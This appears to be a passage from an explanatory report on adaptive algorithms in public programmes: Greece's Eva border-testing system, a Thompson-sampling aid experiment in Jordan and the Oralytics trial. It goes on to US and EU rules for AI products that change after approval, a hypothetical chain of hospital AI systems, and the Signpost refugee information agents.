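The method works because Eva decided how many people of each type to test at each point of entry, then picked the individuals by lottery. The 400 should therefore resemble the 600 it did not test. The researchers used the same method for three rules that tested people in proportion to public figures for their country. The table shows how many infections each rule would have found with the same number of tests, as a share of Eva's total:

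| Rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 73.4% |
| Cases per person | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Deaths per person | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Share of tests that were positive | 79.7% | 87.1% |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the three rules based on public data. Its advantage shrank in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test nearly a third of them, because choosing whom to test matters less when a country can test a larger share of arrivals. The estimates have standard errors of roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, so Eva's October lead over the public-data rules could be chance, but its peak-season lead over random testing is too large to be chance.

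The system's designers made these estimates, although their method does not rely on Eva's own infection estimates being right. The estimates cover infections found at the border, not illness prevented in Greece. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues note in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that Eva stopped when the tourist season ended and Greece went back into lockdown.

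### Why a fixed list would have gone out of date

The public-data rules in that comparison changed with each day's figures, so none of them was a frozen system. Changes to Greece's "grey list" of countries whose travellers had to show a negative test before arriving suggest how a frozen system would have become outdated. On 6 August, the list consisted of Bulgaria, Romania and the Netherlands. By 3 October, Greece had removed the Netherlands and added seven countries, including Spain, Belgium and Poland. An agency that approved a list in early August and kept it all season would have missed those seven.

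Updating the list from public figures would not have solved the problem. The researchers trained models on two weeks of data on cases, deaths and testing to predict which countries' travellers had an infection rate above 0.5%. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, four models scored between 0.504 and 0.523. A fifth, which also used the country each figure came from, reached 0.622. Tourists differ from the people who get tested at home, and governments count cases in different ways. Public case figures also lagged behind infections among travellers, most commonly by nine days.

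Eva learned without human approval and flagged risky countries, but officials decided whether to grey-list them because they wanted to weigh considerations they could not easily put into a formula. The researchers estimate that grey-listing countries nine days earlier than public data would have allowed kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number Eva found at the border in the peak season.

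### Thompson sampling in Jordan

The algorithm in the Jordanian experiment goes back to Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that assigns each option with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the best one. If the data so far suggest a 70% chance that cash is the best help for some group, about 70% of the next people in that group get cash. As the evidence grows, nearly everyone receives the option that appears best. But so few people then receive the other options that it is hard to learn how good those options are, or to notice if the algorithm has picked the wrong one.

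Quinn, Caria and colleagues (2020), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, introduced a version that keeps a minimum share in each option, which they call the Tempered Thompson Algorithm. Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) later published the peer-reviewed version under the same title. The probability of giving treatment $d$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\hat{p}_d + \frac{\gamma}{k}$$

where $\hat{p}_d$ is the estimated chance that $d$ is best for this person's group, $k$ is the number of treatments and $\gamma$ sets how much of the choice is purely random. In Jordan, $k$ was 4 and $\gamma$ was 0.2. A treatment with a 70% chance of being best would go to $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.05$, or 61% of the group, and one with no chance at all would still go to 5%.

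Because of the minimum share, 15% of people continue to get one of the other three treatments even after the algorithm has identified the best one. If each of those three leaves four percentage points fewer people in work, the average loss is 0.6 points. This loss would eventually disappear if $\gamma$ were zero. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would make the experiment an ordinary randomised trial.

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, enrolled 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians in 2019. The three treatments were a cash grant of 65 Jordanian dinars (about $92), information about job interviews and workers' rights, and a "nudge" consisting of a job-search calendar and reminders. The remaining participants got only the 4 dinars and leaflet that everyone received. The algorithm learned separately for 16 groups, defined by nationality, gender, schooling and work experience.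 Like Eva, it used results from the other groups to make its estimates for small groups more stable.

The algorithm's only reward signal was whether a person reported having a paid job in a phone call six weeks later. It had no results for the first six weeks, so each treatment went to a quarter of the participants.

### The benefit that the algorithm could not see

After six weeks, 4.9% of the people with only basic help had paid work, and none of the treatments made a clear difference. The results for the Syrian refugees looked very different in later surveys. The table shows the employment rate with basic help and the percentage points that each treatment added:

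| Syrian refugees | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed with basic help only | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Cash | +1.3 | +5.2 | +3.8 |
| Information | −0.4 | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Nudge | +0.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |

The six-week differences could all be due to chance. By four months, cash had raised refugees' employment by about 70% and their earnings by about 65%. It also helped them keep their jobs, and the poorest benefited most, probably because they could not otherwise afford to look for work. No treatment clearly improved employment or earnings for the Jordanians.

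The later survey results could not influence the algorithm because they were not part of its reward. In the six-week answers alone, cash looked barely better than a leaflet. In the last week of the experiment, the algorithm was still giving the four options to similar shares of people overall. The shares were less equal within some groups, though not always usefully. Nearly 60% of Jordanian women with little schooling and no work experience were getting cash by then, although cash brought Jordanians as a whole no lasting gain in employment.

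Quinn and colleagues estimate that adaptive assignment raised six-week employment by 0.2 percentage points compared with equal random assignment, or about eight extra people in work out of 3,770. They estimate that giving each of the 16 groups its best treatment would have raised employment by 1.7 points over no treatment, compared with 0.6 points for giving everyone the best single treatment. A later programme might therefore gain about one point by using the experiment's findings to target treatments, but the participants themselves did not get this benefit. The 1.7-point estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 3.4.

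Besides the delay, another problem was that the six-week call may have undercounted employment. Reported employment among refugees with basic help more than tripled between that call and the two-month survey, less than three weeks later. Quinn and colleagues think that people understood the question differently. A stranger made the six-week call, while the later interviewers were staff the refugees had already met, so the refugees were probably more willing to mention informal work to them. The researchers believe that with a broader definition of employment, the algorithm would have found the best treatment quickly.

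If the algorithm had waited for four-month results, it would have had nothing to learn from for the first 17 of about 40 weeks of enrolment. Quinn and colleagues suggest looking for early measures that predict the later outcome, but these can mislead too. At two months, the nudge had increased refugees' job applications by 55%, compared with 40% for cash. An algorithm rewarded for applications would have assigned more refugees to the nudge, which had almost no effect on employment by four months.

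Before the results came in, the aid organisation's staff correctly predicted that cash would work best, although local staff greatly overestimated its early effect. Giving every Syrian refugee cash would have put more of them in work at four months than the algorithm did, at a higher cost in grants. But nobody could have known this without trying the treatments. The algorithm kept giving all four treatments to many people, so the later surveys covered enough of them to reveal the effect of cash. It favoured the nudge at first and slowly reversed this only after the 20th week. If the nudge's early lead had been larger, pure Thompson sampling might have given cash to too few refugees to show that it worked.

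### Oralytics and other recent trials

Few systems since Eva have operated at a similar scale. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found that only a few studies had solved large problems in practice, and named Eva as an exception. It found no lockdown or travel policy that relied on reinforcement learning alone. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) evaluated whether a similar approach was feasible for finding infections in a community.

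Health apps have been a more active area. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists trials that used online learning to encourage exercise, manage weight and pain, and help people take their medication. The paper's system, Oralytics, decides twice a day whether to send a patient a prompt about brushing their teeth, and a toothbrush with sensors measures the result.

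The designers already had brushing data from 32 people, but *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that nobody in that study had received messages. The data could show how people brushed, but not how they would react to a prompt, which the system could learn only by sending some. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023. The main trial then enrolled 79 patients between September 2023 and July 2024, and each took part for 70 days.

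Oralytics uses a form of Thompson sampling and updates every Sunday. It makes only 140 decisions per patient, so learning about each person separately would be slow. It therefore pools everyone's data into one model, which speeds up learning but may serve people badly if they react differently from the rest. Its reward is based on brushing quality, with an adjustment for how a prompt now may affect later behaviour, since people who get too many prompts may start to ignore them. The designers estimated these delayed effects in advance instead of waiting to observe them.

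They also fixed the learning procedure before the trial and registered it publicly, so that other scientists could tell exactly what the patients had received. The algorithm's estimates could change each week, but staff were not supposed to redesign it during the trial. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system handled failures. Every morning, the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each patient's trial. If the app could not get a new schedule, it used the last one it had saved. If the system could not calculate a schedule, it decided whether to send each prompt by a coin toss. It also left malformed data out of its updates.

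These safeguards were necessary. The algorithm crashed twice, and patients continued to receive prompts from their saved schedules until it was available again the next day. On another occasion, staff noticed that very few patients had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had sent out blank schedules before the algorithm had finished. A separate engineering fault made seven patients' data unusable.

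A later trial, MiWaves, used similar methods with 122 young adults who wanted help with their cannabis use. On its first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's records were not updated, and one person received a decision meant for someone else. The team fixed this within a day.

All of these were ordinary software faults, and the monitoring mainly covered such faults. Trella and colleagues explicitly excluded bad starting assumptions and changes in the population from their definition of a learning failure. The checks would have caught an algorithm that sent far too many prompts (this never happened), but probably not one that had learned to send them at slightly the wrong times. That mistake does little harm with toothbrushing prompts, but a similar one could do much more if the system were choosing doses of a medicine.

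The trial also cannot show whether learning improved anyone's brushing, because every patient got the same learning system, with no comparison group. The team planned to start a follow-up randomised trial in spring 2025. For now, the papers are better evidence that a small team can run such a system safely than that patients benefit from it.

### Consent, fairness and explanation

Patients volunteered for Oralytics, and a university ethics board approved the consent procedure. Travellers to Greece had less choice, because they had to fill in the form and, if Eva selected them, isolate for 24 to 48 hours while waiting for the result. Bastani and colleagues write that travellers consented to the collection of their data, but the legal basis they give for using it is the public task of protecting health, which does not depend on consent. Refugees who need help are in a similar position, since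 their agreement to take part in an experiment means little if refusing meant they would lose the ordinary service.

Exploration also raises the question of who bears the burden. Eva selected some travellers for testing mainly because Greece had little data on people like them. They had to isolate so that Greece could make better decisions about later arrivals. In Jordan, chance decided who got 65 dinars, when the average Syrian household in the experiment was living on about 2.4 dinars per person per day. People who registered early also benefited less from what the algorithm learned than those who registered later.

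Quinn and colleagues answer that an adaptive trial is easier to defend than an ordinary one, which keeps giving people treatments that appear worse. They suggest a smaller $\gamma$, and so less random assignment, when participants are especially vulnerable. This protects people only if the early outcome is the right one to act on. In Jordan, a smaller $\gamma$ would have made the refugees' treatment depend more on a six-week result that did not show the benefit of cash.

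Leaving people out can also be unfair. Oralytics was meant for marginalised patients, but participants needed fluent English, a smartphone and home Wi-Fi, and the trial excluded people whose living situation was too erratic for regular data collection. What Oralytics learned may not apply to the people who couldn't take part.

European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. Eva's designers wanted to be able to explain its choices, mainly to officials. They chose a risk score partly because it let them justify tests that seemed wasteful by showing that a type of traveller with a moderate but very uncertain risk estimate might be much riskier than it looked. They avoided Thompson sampling partly because its random draws would have been harder to explain. A traveller could get a simpler explanation, such as that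 Greece had few recent test results from their region.

The algorithm used in Jordan assigned support by lottery, and an honest explanation of its decisions has to say so. A refugee who asked why a neighbour got cash might learn that both had a 61% chance of getting it and only the neighbour was drawn. The programme can explain this only if it saved the probability when it made the decision, because the algorithm changes it later. Researchers can also use the saved probabilities to estimate what another rule would have achieved, as they did for Eva.

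### What the programmes had in common

| | Eva | Jordan | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People served | About 42,000 households a day in peak season | 3,770 | 79 |
| Options | Test or not | Four kinds of support | Prompt or not |
| Outcome | Laboratory result | Reported paid work | Brushing measured by sensors |
| Delay before learning | Up to two days for results | Six weeks | Up to a week between updates |
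| Length of programme | 12 weeks | About 40 weeks of enrolment | 10 months |

Unlike the convoys and the petrol stations, each programme had one central learner, so no second algorithm was changing the results it learned from. People still reacted to its decisions, however. A week after Greece grey-listed a country, arrivals from there were 39% lower than they would otherwise have been. When several countries joined the list at once in mid-August, Eva temporarily explored much more to learn about the travellers who still came.

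A system with two or four options can try each one many times, but an agent that writes its own replies has a practically unlimited number and may never send the same one twice. Eva and Oralytics also learned from physical measurements, which do not depend on whether a person trusts the interviewer. The programme in Jordan relied on what people said over the phone, and its algorithm learned the least.

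All three programmes involved experts throughout. Eva's team met the Greek government's scientific advisers twice a week, Oralytics staff checked a dashboard every day, and the researchers in Jordan registered their analysis plan before they began. This expertise is harder to get than the software. Eva's computing cost $17 to $25 a day, but the testing programme around it needed 32 laboratories and about 400 health workers.

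Finally, each programme ended, and researchers could then examine what the system had learned before anyone used it again. Ending also limited how long an unnoticed mistake could last. A service that people rely on all year has no natural stopping point, so its managers would have to schedule one.

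## Rules for products that change after approval

Medical regulation provides a stopping point that a year-round service lacks. A manufacturer submits one version of a product, the regulator reviews it, and any later change that could significantly affect safety goes back for another review. This suits products that rarely change better than it suits software, which a manufacturer could retrain every month, because each improvement would have to wait for a review. The United States and the European Union now both let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance.

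### The American plan for medical devices

In the US, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test each one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The legal basis, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers all medical devices, with or without AI.

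FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August. It recommends the same three parts as the version it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It also keeps a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The basic procedure is therefore still the one FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers are not required to have a plan.

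The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the performance the changed device should reach. It should also state whether updates will install automatically or a person will release them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or copies in different hospitals will differ.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure. Every change in the description needs matching methods and measures in the protocol.

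Finally, the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests in the protocol reduce the risks. It also has to consider the changes together, because two changes that are each safe can be unsafe in combination. For example, a heart monitor might be updated to ignore any abnormal rhythm shorter than 10 seconds, which removes a lot of noise. A second update might make it analyse recordings in pieces of 15 seconds instead of 60. Many real abnormalities would then be split between two pieces, and the monitor would ignore both parts as too short.

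### A patient monitor under a plan

Patient monitoring software is the first of six example products in the December 2024 guidance. A simple plan for this kind of software, using invented numbers, shows how the procedure sorts updates.

Suppose the approved software monitors patients' heart rate and breathing and alerts nurses when someone is getting worse. It catches 90% of deteriorations and raises 40 false alarms a day. The plan lets the manufacturer reduce false alarms by retraining the software on new recordings from the same kinds of patient. The new version must still catch at least 90% of deteriorations in recordings that the manufacturer keeps out of training.

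Under the flowchart, a manufacturer can release an update and record its analysis in its own quality system if the description includes the change and the manufacturer followed the protocol's methods and met its performance criteria. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and the FDA expects that most of these changes will need a new submission.

| New version | In the description? | Protocol followed and criteria met? | Result |
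|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 91%, with 28 false alarms | Yes | Yes | Release under the plan |
| Catches 87%, with 15 false alarms | Yes | No, it misses too many patients | No release under the plan |
| Catches 93%, but on recordings from its own training | Yes | No, the test was invalid | No release under the plan |
| Also predicts deterioration an hour ahead | No | Does not matter | Ordinary rules, probably a new submission |

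The fourth version might help patients more than any of the others, but it would probably take the longest to reach them.

Chance can affect these tests too. If the recordings include 200 deteriorations, a version that catches 87% of deteriorations on average will score 90% or more about one time in eight. A careful plan would therefore also state the size of the test and a margin for error.

Other rules limit how far a device can change from the version the FDA reviewed. A plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it must file a new submission that establishes the plan again. Most changes to the plan itself also need review.

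Many devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. Otherwise, a device could gain approval by matching a version that the FDA had never examined.

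### Automatic updates and local versions

A plan can cover automatic updates, so in principle an authorised device could learn continuously. But the manufacturer would have to decide in advance everything a person would otherwise check before a release. For the patient monitor, this includes how the software finds out which patients really deteriorated. If it counted only patients whom nurses had moved to intensive care, it would learn to predict the nurses' decisions and, because its alarms influence those decisions, partly its own alarms.

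Local versions are attractive because hospitals treat different patients, but each version needs its own evidence. If a proper test requires 200 cases of patient deterioration and a small hospital sees 50 a year, the hospital would need four years to test one local update. A manufacturer that pools data from 40 such hospitals could collect 200 cases in about five weeks, but the pooled result could look good even if the version at one hospital does badly.

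The FDA first proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper. It noted that the AI devices it had authorised by then typically had "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. Manufacturers have since shown strong interest in plans. Counting the devices with plans would not show how many learn continuously, because a plan may cover only a yearly retraining that staff test and release by hand, with the algorithm locked between releases.

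### How the EU treats systems that continue to learn

The strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in areas such as employment, essential services and asylum. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

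A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

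Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. A change in such a system is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, this kind of learning means automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, and the first assessment must have examined the changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that the exception can cover online learning from users as long as the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

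For some systems, a provider could describe those limits completely. Oralytics could only send a toothbrushing prompt or not send one, so a document could list everything it might learn to do. A large neural network is much harder to describe in advance. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that a deep learning provider generally can't be sure of anticipating a change before the new data arrive. A provider could get round this by proving a limit on how much a given amount of training can change behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that does this for general-purpose models and doubt that one will appear soon.

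The provider of a large model that keeps learning can therefore specify the training procedure, the tests and the permitted limits in advance, but not exactly how the model will change. The Act does not make clear whether this is enough. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on substantial modification, but they had not appeared when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

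CERRE uses a hiring tool to show how unclear the boundary is. An employer might retrain the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist using the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the language model inside it. The tool's purpose stays the same each time, but any of these changes could affect which groups of applicants get interviews. The answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to make that assessment broad. An A/B test on live users could also count as either research on a new version or the release of a modified system.

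The organisation that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, even if it bought the original from someone else. A hospital that let a purchased system learn beyond the vendor's documented limits could therefore take on the vendor's legal duties.

### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' later inputs. Developers must also address any such feedback loops.

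Suppose two groups of 100 patients each include 10 who deteriorate. The software rates the first group as riskier, so nurses watch it closely and record 9 of the 10 deteriorations. In the second group they record only 5. If the software retrains on these records, it estimates the risk at 9% for the first group and 5% for the second, although the true figure is 10% for both. Nurses then watch the second group even less. One remedy is to monitor a random sample of the second group closely. Eva did something similar when it tested travellers about whom Greece had little information.

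Providers must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to see whether it needs correction. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the provider must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 72 also requires this monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems.

Under the Act, a certificate from an outside assessor also expires, after at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. But for seven of the eight areas of listed uses, including employment and asylum, the provider normally does the assessment itself, so there is no outside certificate to expire.

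### When the EU rules apply

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

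A high-risk system already in use when the requirements start to apply must meet them only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private hospital could therefore avoid the requirements by leaving an old system as it is, even if an update would make it safer.

### Four hospital systems and one approved update

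Both regimes work best when a product does its job alone. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where four high-risk AI systems from different vendors pass information to one another. Each has passed its own assessment:

| System | What it does | What it takes from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | A's risk rating |
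| C | Warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates afterwards | A's risk class, which sets how easily the alarm goes off |
| D | Helps allocate beds and decide on discharge | C's estimate of deterioration |

System C has tight alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that nurses do not get too many false alarms.

The vendor of System A then retrains it on data from more recent patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in a change control plan. CERRE concludes that the update, judged on its own, is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive scores outside the range their vendors validated.

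In this example with invented numbers, an 80-year-old woman has an operation. The old version of System A would have put her risk of death or major complications at 12%. The new version puts it at about 8%, which is the true rate for patients like her. The hospital counts patients as high-risk from 10%, so the update moves her into the low-risk class. At 10 p.m. after the operation, she is breathing 18 times a minute, and the rate rises by one breath per minute every hour as an infection develops.

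| | Old System A | New System A |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimated risk | 12% | 8% |
| Her class | High risk | Low risk |
| Breathing rate that sets off System C's alarm | 22 a minute | 26 a minute |
| Time of the alarm | 2 a.m. | 6 a.m. |

A more accurate estimate has delayed her alarm by four hours. When the vendor of System C tested it, patients like her were in the high-risk class because the old version of System A overestimated their risk. The low-risk class was mostly younger people who rarely deteriorated, so the loose threshold appeared safe, but nobody had tested that threshold on 80-year-olds with a true risk of 8%.

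The update could also cause problems in the other systems. System B treats higher-risk patients more cautiously, so it might now suggest more anaesthetic for her. If System C underestimates her chance of deteriorating, System D might give her intensive care bed to someone else.

The looser threshold also has the benefit of giving nurses fewer false alarms. If 200 patients a year change class and 20 of those deteriorate at night, the tight threshold might catch 18 in time and the loose one 12. Whether six more late alarms outweigh several hundred fewer false ones is a clinical question, but under either regime the update could go ahead without anyone having considered that question.

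If System C were allowed to learn, it might eventually tighten its threshold for elderly patients, but only after some late alarms. System A's next version would then train on patients whose outcomes depended partly on System C, so each system's learning would alter the other's data.

### Who would notice

The vendor of System A has tests showing that its product improved. The vendor of System C has not changed anything, so it has no reason to run a test, and it may not know about System A's update. CERRE finds that the AI Act includes little guidance on how companies in such a chain should tell one another about changes. The duty to analyse interactions between systems helps only if a vendor knows which other systems its product is connected to and can get their data.

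The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) begin to address linked systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft treats several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This stops a company from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. But the rule applies to classification and does not settle who must retest the other parts when one changes. CERRE also leaves that question open.

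The hospital is best placed to find the problem, since only it can see all four systems. Before accepting the update, it could run last year's patient records through the whole chain, once with each version of System A, and compare the alarm times. A simpler check is to count how many patients fall into each class. If the high-risk share drops from 30% to 20% overnight while the patient mix stays the same, staff know that System C is working under new conditions. For either check to prevent harm, the hospital needs advance notice of the update and the ability to keep the old version until the check is finished.

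### Planned change under the two regimes

| | US plan for AI medical devices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices | High-risk AI in many fields, including medical devices |
| Who reviews planned changes | The FDA | An outside assessor or the provider itself, depending on the system |
| What the manufacturer must specify | Each change, the methods and tests for it, and its risks | Changes determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation |
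| Unplanned changes | Ordinary rules, usually a new submission if significant | A new assessment if they affect compliance or alter the purpose |
| Status in December 2026 | In use, optional | High-risk requirements not yet in force |

The American guidance explains in more detail what manufacturers should write, while the European exception refers directly to systems that keep learning. Both are written for a single product with one responsible company. The impact assessment in a US plan covers how several changes to a device combine, but it would not reveal that another vendor's device depends on the first device's scores.

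### Do the plans slow useful updates?

Critics can object that nobody knows in advance which improvements will matter most. If a manufacturer discovers how to predict deterioration an hour ahead, its existing plan won't cover the change, so patients have to wait for a review. Writing a plan is also a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. In the EU, CERRE warns that if too many updates counted as substantial, providers might stop improving their systems to avoid repeating the compliance work. It wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, and recommends publishing examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Apple, Microsoft and other companies that would benefit from lighter rules gave support or input to CERRE's series, although the paper's author takes full responsibility for its conclusions.

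But a plan is meant to save time compared with the ordinary procedure. In the US it is optional, and it covers only changes that would generally need a new submission anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an update would catch three more deteriorations a month, and that testing takes one month and a new review takes five. Without a plan, 18 patients would miss the benefit during the six-month wait, compared with three if a plan let the update go out after testing alone.

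Releasing the update immediately would still avoid those three missed deteriorations. But if one update in ten is harmful, and a harmful one causes five missed deteriorations a month for a year before anyone notices, skipping the test causes an average of six per update. Delaying the nine good updates in ten causes an average of 2.7 per update. The month of testing is therefore worthwhile if the test catches at least 45% of the harmful updates.

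Others may worry that advance approval is too permissive, because many small updates could add up to a very different product. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether individually minor updates have together become a substantial modification, though it concedes this would add compliance work. Such a review could catch a slow decline in one product, but it would not help the woman in the hospital, because System A changed only once, and for the better. To protect her, someone would have to review the four systems together.

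## A refugee information service built from several agents

The hospital's four systems came from different vendors, and nobody had a clear duty to review them together. Signpost, an information service for refugees and other people in crisis, also links several programs, but one project controls them all. People write in to ask how to get a document or where to find services. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), the aid organisation that enrolled the refugees in the Jordanian experiment, leads Signpost. The consortium also includes Mercy Corps, Internews and local partners, according to Signpost's announcement of its AI laboratory. According to a July statement by the International Rescue Committee (2026), Signpost's reach is more than 20 million users in nearly 30 countries and over 25 languages.

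Most of these users read published information and never exchange messages with anyone. In a May 2023 overview, Signpost (2023) counted 8.2 million unique users, and its staff had responded directly to 142,000 of them, fewer than 2%. Research showed that this personal help made the difference to people, but it was hard to provide on a large scale, so the International Rescue Committee cautiously began to explore AI. Work on a chatbot started in February 2024, and a pilot in which people reviewed its drafts began that August.

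### The path of one question

Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* follows a question from Abbas, a man in Baghdad who asks on WhatsApp how to get a passport in Iraq. A program called the router first classifies his message as a request for contact details, for information about services or for a conversation with a person, though Signpost was still building the last option when it wrote the explainer. The router classifies Abbas's question as a request for information and extracts "get", "passport" and "iraq" as search terms.

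The system then converts the terms into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and compares it with vectors for passages from almost 30,000 Signpost articles and its listings of local services. One common measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the vector for the question and $d$ is the vector for a passage. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for travel documents and one for health, and the question was (0.9, 0.1). A passage at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.99, and one at (0.2, 0.9) would score 0.32. Real vectors contain many more numbers but are compared in the same way. This lets the system answer a question about passports with an article that only mentions "travel documents".

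Next, the chatbot sends a language model the question, the best passages and 166 standing rules. One rule is that the model must say it does not know the answer when the articles do not contain it. A checking program, which Signpost compares to a small language model, then tests the draft against 58 further rules and rewrites or removes anything that breaks them. One of these rules requires the system to alert a person immediately if a user mentions self-harm. After these checks, Abbas gets an answer with its sources listed at the end.

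Each program depends on the one before it. If the router classifies a plea for protection as a request for information, the later steps may produce a good answer to the wrong question. The final check compares the draft with rules about conduct, not with conditions in Baghdad, so a kind, well-sourced answer based on an outdated article could pass all 58 tests.

The IRC has since built a platform, Signpost AI, on which staff create separate agents for jobs including education, resettlement and anti-trafficking work. For each agent, staff write something like a job description that sets out its role, workflow, the limits of its knowledge and its safety rules.

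### What the pilots found

In the early pilots, the AI's drafts met Signpost's quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, according to the International Rescue Committee. But nobody knew in advance which drafts would fall short, so a person still had to review every reply before it went out.

The 75% may not measure factual accuracy. Signpost's quality framework has four dimensions: whether a reply suits someone who may be traumatised, addresses the person's own concern, is safe, and is honest about what Signpost can do. The team considered making accuracy a separate dimension but decided that these four already partly covered it.

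A 70% gain would also leave most users without personal help. In 2023, it would have raised the number who received a direct response from 142,000 to about 241,000, or 3% of users. To help many more people, the agents would have to answer some of them without review. Suppose an automatic check stopped 80% of the bad drafts and let every good one through. Out of 100 drafts, 75 good ones and 5 bad ones would reach people, so about 6% of the replies would be bad. That might be tolerable if the bad replies were usually just cold in tone, but not if they usually gave the address of a closed clinic.

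Later reports mostly measure reach. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a project profile on the website of data.org, one of the funders, reports 9,202 people served, 11 countries reached and 8 languages added, including Dari, Pashto and Hausa. It lists successful pilots in Kenya, Greece, Italy, El Salvador, Mexico and Libya. The IRC reports pilots in eight countries, where the agents supported staff and in some places dealt with users directly. Its July 2026 statement says AI helps moderators reply by text and voice and makes response times much shorter, but gives no figure. None of these sources reports whether people who got an AI-assisted answer were more likely to obtain a passport or reach a clinic. The IRC writes that "the jury is still out" on whether its current programmes will have the impact it hopes for.

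### Who changes the agents

Signpost's product roadmap covers the 2024 pilots and the plans for 2025. It describes a process in which staff study moderators' work, build a feature, pilot it and refine it using moderators' feedback. The 2025 plans included better version records and permissions for the tool that builds agents, and a go/no-go test of whether agents were ready to answer clients directly. The roadmap contains no feature that would let an agent change itself in response to users' ratings.

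Signpost's protection officers, who specialise in keeping clients safe, noticed that the chatbot was telling people what to do in an authoritative tone. Someone deciding whether to report a violent relative may follow such an order without realising that there are other options. Ratings might never have revealed the problem, since a confident instruction can feel like good service. The officers agreed that Signpost needed to track it, which led to the fourth quality dimension, on managing expectations.

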